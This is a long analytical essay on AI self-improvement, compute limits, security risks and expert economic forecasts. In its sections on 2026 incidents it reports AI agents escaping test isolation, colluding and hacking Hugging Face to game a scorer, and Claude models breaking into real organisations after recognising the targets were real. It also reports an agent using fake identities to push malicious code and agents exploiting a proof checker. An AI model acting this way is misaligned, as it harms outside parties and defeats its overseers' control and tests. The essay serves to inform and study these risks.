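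The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has stressed how easily copies can share what they learn. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers called weights. If a thousand identical copies each study different material, the operator can average the adjustments and give every copy some of what the others learned, whereas people have to explain things to one another in words. Sharing what they learn this way works mainly during training. Companies usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, and nobody has yet solved the problem of how to let a model keep learning on the job. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a record of somebody else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to decide.

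Large groups of copies of an AI could be easier to manage than large groups of people. A chief executive cannot talk to 50,000 employees, so companies need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. An AI in charge of 50,000 copies could read everything they wrote. However, the copies would share the same blind spots. Human teams do well partly because their members know different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of nearly identical models can gain as much from working together.

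### How many copies one company could run

Training a large model takes vastly more computation than running it for a day, so the chips that trained a human-level system could afterwards run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, made this argument in 2022. Dario Amodei of Anthropic relied on it in 2024 when he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The population of that country depends on a few inputs, and every one used here is an assumption:

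- Training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) over 100 days.
- The finished model needs 2 × 10¹² operations for each token, a word or piece of a word that it reads or writes.
- One worker's thinking amounts to 20 tokens a second.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Each worker needs 20 × 2 × 10¹², or 4 × 10¹³, operations a second, so the chips can run about 1.4 million workers.

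That number is probably too high. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, which matters less in training. At a tenth of the efficiency, the same chips would run about 140,000 workers. The result also falls to 140,000 if each worker needs 200 tokens a second instead of 20, and this rate is the least certain input. Twenty tokens a second is about 15 words a second, much faster than anybody speaks, but current systems write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and nobody knows how much of that a human-level worker would need.

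To convert these numbers into hours, power and money, suppose that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, draws 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling, and rents for $2 an hour. The company would then have about 145,000 chips, drawing some 200 megawatts. Suppose also that the world has nine million full-time researchers in all fields.

| | Same efficiency as in training | One tenth of that efficiency |
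|---|---|---|
| Workers running at once | 1.4 million | 140,000 |
| Equivalent in people working 40 hours a week | 6.1 million | 610,000 |
| Working hours compared with all the world's researchers | 68% | 7% |
| Power per worker | 140 watts | 1.4 kilowatts |
| Chip rental per worker and hour | $0.20 | $2 |

Even the lower figure is large for a single company, and it far exceeds the number of people who now do the most valuable AI research. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that there might be only "double digits" of top researchers behind the biggest innovations. But a real company would use many of its chips to serve customers and train the next model. If it kept a tenth of them for research, the lower figure would fall to 14,000 workers.

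These numbers would also change quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, through better chips and better algorithms. At that rate, a company that started at a tenth of the efficiency would make up the difference in about 20 months. They acknowledge that the trend may not last, and that more advanced systems may need much more computation for each step.

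### The billions of minds that already exist

A sceptic can answer that the world already has more than eight billion minds, and that a great many of them are unemployed or do work far below their abilities. In poor countries a willing adult can be hired for a few dollars a day. Yet hardly anyone expects that ten times as many people would make discoveries ten times as fast, and no government tries to speed up science by raising the birth rate. If a shortage of minds were holding back progress, somebody would presumably have put the idle ones to work. On this view, people lack tools and materials. A Bronze Age smith was as intelligent as a modern engineer but could not make steel, because he had neither a hot enough furnace nor a supply of iron.

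This is a good objection to the idea that output rises in step with the number of minds. But a copy of an expert differs from an idle person in cost, skill and ease of coordination. Someone who leaves school at 14 may have the talent to design chips, but would first need ten or more years of education, along with food, housing and perhaps a visa. Employers pay AI researchers very large salaries while millions of people look for work, which suggests that the shortage is of a particular skill. Copying would let a company multiply that skill. The copies would also have the same training and could read all of one another's notes, whereas a firm that hired 100,000 people would spend years recruiting them and teaching them to work together.

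The history of research gives some support to both sides. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at the same rate. Each added researcher contributed less, but together they kept progress going, and the industry thought them worth paying for. That expansion took half a century, but an operator with enough chips could multiply its digital researchers by 18 within weeks, or within hours if it took the chips from other work.

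Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this by raising research effort to a power, λ (lambda), to get the speed of progress. With 100 times as many researchers, progress would be 10 times as fast if λ were 0.5 and about 4 times as fast if it were 0.3. Even at the lower speed, a field would make about 40 years of ordinary progress in ten years.

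More minds would not by themselves bring more chips, more power, faster experiments or permission to act. On the assumptions in the table, 100 million AI workers at the lower efficiency would draw 140 gigawatts, well over a quarter of average US electricity use, and power stations and the lines to connect them take years to build. Experiments also limit the value of speed. If a project takes six months of thought and six months of laboratory work, a team that thinks ten times as fast will still need more than six and a half months. Making a million copies of an AI would also not change a hospital's refusal to let it prescribe drugs.

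The argument from idle minds is therefore strong for construction, farming and drug trials, where most of the time is spent handling materials and waiting. It is much weaker for mathematics, software and much of AI research, which consist mostly of skilled thought and need only a computer.

### Self-improvement as a loop

Recursive self-improvement starts when AI systems that do research find algorithms that get the same performance from less computation. The same chips can then train a more capable model, which does more of the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this does not follow, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last.

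They ask instead under what conditions AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no staff and no chips. In their model, this depends on the product of three effects:

loop strength = (effect of research effort on algorithms) × (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort)

Each effect is a ratio of proportional changes, and the effect of effort on algorithms already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the product is above 1, each turn of the loop adds more than the one before, and the acceleration sustains itself. If it is below 1, each turn adds less. With a product of one half, an improvement of 10 per cent leads to a further 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of about 20 per cent.

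To quantify the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so increasing effort by some percentage seems to increase efficiency by the same percentage. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points in turn double research effort, which requires each point to increase effort by about 15 per cent.

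The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, a little over half the strength the loop needs.

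Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Research also needs chips as well as labour, so research as a whole gains less than the work that people do. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones, since a model that can carry out a whole experiment helps more than one that completes a line of code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

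The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Much of this disagreement could come from how far people trust engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, those gains come to 2 to 4 per cent a point, and the loop would need to be roughly four to seven times stronger. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

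All these estimates describe AI that helps human researchers. If AI replaced them, the feedback loop could become much stronger quite suddenly. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that feedback could then outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Partial automation would have a much smaller effect, because the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better technology makes digital researchers cheaper to run and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper copies cannot make up for a missing skill, so a few systems with better judgement might add far more than a million mediocre researchers.

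Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until somebody improves the other process. Some improvements also have natural limits. A program that already uses half a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### Whether the loop would run short of experiments

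AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. A million digital researchers with a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this limit is. In their model,

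speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for experiments and L is the number of researchers, human or digital. The exponent φ (phi) shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, λ again allows for duplicated effort, and θ (theta) is a constant. The function F combines computing power and researchers. How well one can replace the other depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which also governs the effect of weak links in the wider economy.

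If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps F no matter how many digital researchers there are. Algorithms could then improve explosively only if φ were above 1, in which case a constant human staff could eventually produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. An explosion then requires only that φ and λ add up to more than 1, which is possible on present evidence.

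One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds to such a change by buying far more computing per researcher, computing can probably substitute easily for researchers, which means σ is high. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

Their other model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Methods that work on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need tests close to the size of the newest models. Those models have grown so much that the price of one such test rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding digital researchers without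 adding experiments would not speed up progress.

Data from the same companies and years are thus consistent with either a possible explosion or no acceleration, depending on the model. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which model is right. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that each company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that implies the company used nine times as much for research as for final training runs, although the two figures may define research differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that both results could be wrong if it changed a lot.

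The pessimistic result also assumes that AI would be no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If it were better, it would need fewer large experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress in algorithms mainly benefited large models. Small tests could miss such improvements, and even if researchers found them, a company would need more chips to benefit. The need for experiments is therefore a serious reason to doubt a sudden explosion, but nobody has measured that need well enough to rule one out.

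A faster loop would also need a reliable way to tell whether each new model is better than the last. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others soon copied the trick, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. A company that let such agents improve its models without supervision could end up with systems that were good mainly at passing its tests.

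### Evidence from 2026

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This figure comes from an automation index rated by Anthropic's own models. The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, and a company can hand over a quarter of its work without getting results any sooner. Anthropic's claim about speed at that time was more modest. Its report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that progress had become at least 1.5 times as fast, which is short of a doubling.

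About six weeks later METR published a study for which Anthropic had given it unusually deep access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports its finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Noah Smith's essay *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

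This is the best evidence so far that the loop has a measurable effect, but outsiders can check little of it because METR used Anthropic's internal capability index and much of the underlying data is secret. The study reports no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a sceptic would most want to read, from the published version.

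A doubled pace of progress does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself, although Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, takes it to mean that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop with half the critical strength would eventually double the rate of progress, as long as the company kept adding staff and chips as quickly as before. Their figure of 9 per cent a point implies a loop only slightly stronger than that. METR's result is therefore consistent with a loop that still depends on growing inputs, but also with one that is about to cross the threshold. If progress kept accelerating after a company had stopped adding chips, that would be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

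In September Naam had argued that there was no sign of faster progress. METR's finding counts against this, at least for Anthropic. Naam was relying on public information, and Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from the public models alone that the trend has not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only if one includes models that Anthropic has not released.

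Naam has since made a different argument, which METR's study does not answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. Forecasts based on benchmarks imply that by 2027 AI will be able to do tasks that take a person years. But between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has not published comparable figures. Both findings could be true, since AI that can do only short tasks may still double the pace of research if it does enormous numbers of them and people combine the results.

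Longer research projects are still much harder for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public, and gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

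The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When other AI systems criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions, showed nearly all the same faults.

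Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the question in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, have also argued publicly that AI is far from improving itself, but they were not the reviewers, and the team released most of its material for others to judge. The study tests whether a researcher can hand over a whole project to AI and get back something useful, which matters a great deal for a self-improvement loop without people. It is weaker evidence about a loop in which people choose the questions and AI does the engineering, which seems to be what has sped up work at Anthropic.

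AI's judgement about research may improve as quickly as its other skills have. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, points out that in 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but three years later it was solving famous mathematical problems. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, where persistence uncovers many small improvements. The comparison is plausible for making a training program run faster, because a computer can check the result at once. It is less clear for deciding which of ten failed projects deserves another month, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst at this kind of judgement.

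### What self-improvement would leave unchanged

An acceleration in AI progress could stay largely inside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. A system might become superb at software and mathematics, where it can test its own work thousands of times a day, and improve much more slowly at running a school or managing a building site. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Economic growth could then stay within its normal range for some years, although a breakthrough in how systems learn could extend the gains to broad capabilities.

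The loop also needs political consent for its buildings and power lines. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*, and has stopped projects worth $85 billion over three years. But AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips, and investors have been willing to fund those purchases in advance. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3 times a year. Limits on chips and power would probably only slow growth in the number of digital workers, which would already be high.

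Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because they think outside obstacles would limit how powerful systems are built as well as how they are used. The limits on building are probably weaker than the legal limits on use. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips each AI worker needs, so a system that improves its own design can partly offset a chip shortage. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. METR's study makes that claim harder to defend, even if no company has yet built a self-improvement loop that runs without people.

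Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve its own capabilities. They also describe their view as a tightly connected whole, and say that if they are mistaken they will probably be "wrong wholesale". In July 2026 Narayanan named recursive self-improvement as an example of a discontinuity after which the framework might no longer apply. He said that people should take it seriously, but that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That could remain true even if AI crosses the threshold into recursive self-improvement, because employers would still have to decide to use the result. But his claim is about employment, and a company or an army with millions of skilled digital workers could use them without waiting for other employers.

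## Why AI could do great harm before it is widely adopted

AI could have a major effect on security while its effect on growth and employment is still marginal. The economic gains have to wait until companies change how they work. Attackers can use AI to break into those companies sooner, because they need no licence, have no customers to reassure, and can often try again after a failure. An AI system that acts outside its instructions can also do damage on the first day anybody runs it.

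### One success against many

Suppose that a hospital has to make ten changes before an AI system saves it any money, and that each change has a 90 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Now suppose that an intruder has one chance in 1,000 of getting into the hospital's network at each attempt. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

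1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each attempt at an attack independently has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that when an attempt costs little, an attacker can profit from a few successes among many failures, so AI agents need not be expert hackers to be effective.

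The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success because it assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one AI have the same blind spots, so a method that fails once may fail every time, and a defender who notices the failures can close the gap. Getting in may also be only the first of several steps, and the attack fails if any of them does. Attackers have the greatest advantage where each attempt takes few resources and one success is enough to do damage, which is more often true of software than of physical weapons.

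Writers who expect slow economic change accept that AI could do great harm before it is widely adopted. Jones thinks that weak links "may actually speed up the risks", because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. His example is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

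Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their work on the economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) observes that American growth is average and unemployment is below 5 per cent, but he does not find this reassuring about safety. In their summary, he argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it acquires dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

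Narayanan and Kapoor reject his conclusion that governments may need to keep some AI products off the market, but they agree that the economic and safety questions are separate. Their jobs forecast depends on how fast organisations adopt AI, while their view of its dangers depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability and on how well society prepares. Ordinary growth figures therefore support the jobs forecast but provide almost no evidence about the dangers. This does not show that the dangers are large, and until the summer of 2026 most of the evidence about them came from simulations.

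### Three sets of incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for METR. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents, many of which had impossible tasks, were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to the test, as early accounts had said. Their written reasoning shows that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside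 their assignment.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* ("Hugging Face had to repel an AI attack with an open language model").

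The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face closed the point of entry, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents were responsible, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm about related activity on 27 June, but staff decided they did not need to stop the test then running.

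METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information before publication. The basic facts are still well supported, because both the victim and the company responsible have confirmed them.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, although its instructions said that it had none and was in a simulation. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's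 real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems before the hosting site automatically removed it about an hour later. A newer, unreleased model stopped of its own accord when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, which had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to do what people intend. That description fits the open internet connection, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because in all four of its runs the model recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who ran the test a few hundred times would probably have seen nothing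 wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a much higher rate in a single hard test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and found no resulting harm to outside parties. But it warned that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

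### How much these incidents prove

The incidents of July 2026 showed beyond reasonable doubt that AI agents can break into real organisations without anybody telling them to, and that both the operator and the victim may take days or months to notice. They are not evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe. The damage amounted to some stolen credentials and data and a few weeks of repairs, whereas NotPetya, a computer virus that spread from Ukraine in 2017, cost companies around the world about $10 billion by an American government estimate. None of the three sets of incidents was unusually damaging for cybercrime, so AI was still marginal on the security measure.

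Such systems could do more damage than this, because these agents were only trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. A person who did want to break things could use the same skills to attack a power company. All three organisations were testing models without the full protections of the public versions, and Anthropic says those protections would have blocked what Claude did. Such protections offer some reassurance while attackers have to use a company's own service, but much less once they can download a model of similar ability and run it themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think downloadable models are only months behind the best.

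Forecasts of what comes next vary widely. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe "close to zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal judgement, and that the July attack gives no rate from which to calculate the risk of a future disaster. The same objection applies to Amodei's date. Reaching 41 servers at one company falls far short of holding millions of machines while their owners try to take them back. But even if Amodei's scenario killed nobody, its effects would be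 far from marginal, so Delangue's estimate does not contradict it.

Stuart Russell takes a position between them. In November he said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, so far only in cyberspace, and that they could easily occur in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

People can also see AI attacks where there are none. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic control had failures in November 2026, the US Secretary of Homeland Security repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, although he himself was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at the bank and the installation of a router at the aviation authority. Large systems fail often enough that an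 outage alone is poor evidence of an attack.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same AI to search for flaws. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, they did this with earlier tools. For years, programs that test software automatically have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these programs, but defenders benefited more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

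Some direct evidence about AI now comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

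That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell sharply because disclosures more than doubled while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became less successful. They also come from rich firms with a head start, and the result could be different once attackers have an equally good model.

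Whether attackers or defenders gain depends on whose costs fall faster, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that well-resourced defenders may gain while weaker organisations fall further behind. A software company can repair a flaw overnight, but a hospital is protected only once it installs the repair, and many hospitals run old equipment that they are afraid to update. Slow adoption is the best reason to expect small economic effects, but it makes the security problem worse, because organisations that take ten years to benefit from AI may also take years to defend themselves with it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They recall that early internet attacks "completely upset" the balance for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They think society can prepare for the next such period,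 but say that governments have done little so far.

When Hugging Face investigated an attack, its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the commercial models they tried first blocked their requests, because the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use a model they could download and run on the company's own machines, which a small clinic would struggle to do in an emergency.

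### Why a biological attack is harder

The asymmetry is weaker in biology. A failed attempt to make a biological weapon could take months of work and lead to an arrest, whereas a failed computer break-in may cost only a few cents. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten attempts would give only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at all. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even if an AI supplied all the written knowledge, the attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skills learned by doing. Sellers and governments can carry out checks at several points along the way.

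*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI makes up for missing practical skill. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks relevant to work with viruses, using either AI models or the internet alone. The models of the time beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Yet only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

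This trial is the best public evidence that an AI can score high on a written test without being able to turn a beginner into a capable biologist. It does not rule out that AI helps, because only about nine people completed the core tasks, and the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The models tested date from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of their much stronger successors.

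Defence is also harder in biology, because a human body cannot be repaired with a software update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. A single successful attack could also kill far more people than a break-in at a software company, so even a small probability may deserve attention. Trained biologists would be the most likely to succeed. They already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, so a trial of beginners is poor evidence of how much AI would help them.

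## What experts forecast, and how such forecasts have fared

No trial can show in advance how human-level AI would affect a whole economy, so both sides appeal to experts. Most surveys have asked experts when AI will reach some level of ability, which leaves open what would happen next. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen to the American economy if very capable AI arrived by 2030. Their survey bears more directly on whether AI would stay marginal than any forecast of dates does, because even respondents who thought such AI was far off had to estimate its effects.

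### The survey and its three scenarios

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and 14 co-authors ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They collected answers from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They mostly report the company employees and policy researchers together, as 52 "AI experts". The questions took about eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

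- *Slow progress*: AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help.
- *Moderate progress*: AI is "an effective collaborator across creative, corporate, and technical arenas". It can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and replace nearly all of a company's customer-service staff. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
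- *Rapid progress*: AI can compete with "the best human minds and workers" and surpass them. It cuts years of research to months or days, no freelance programmer or paralegal can outperform it, and it can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people.

An ability counted only if AI could match a professional's reliability for no more than the professional's pay. The descriptions covered abilities but not adoption, so respondents had to judge for themselves how much laws, habits and costs would limit AI's use.

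On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario an average of 13 per cent, and the public gave it 18 per cent. The economists disagreed widely, with a quarter giving the slow scenario 17 per cent or less and another quarter giving it 60 per cent or more.

The rapid scenario goes well beyond human-level AI, since it includes superhuman ability and capable robots. Human-level AI without such robots would fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios. If growth stayed normal in the rapid scenario, it would presumably stay normal with human-level AI too.

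### Growth and work if AI surpasses people

Respondents gave a middle forecast for each scenario. For the rapid scenario they also gave a low forecast, with a 10 per cent chance that the result would be lower, and a high one, with a 10 per cent chance that it would be higher. The table shows each group's median answers, with the low and high forecasts in brackets. Growth is the yearly average over five years. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent in January 2025.

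| Forecast for the rapid scenario | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |
| Participation, 2030 | 59% (55–62) | 60% (55–64) | 59% (54–63) | 60% (57–64) |
| Participation, 2050 | 55% (46–61) | 54% (46–61) | 55% (47–63) | 58% (53–63) |

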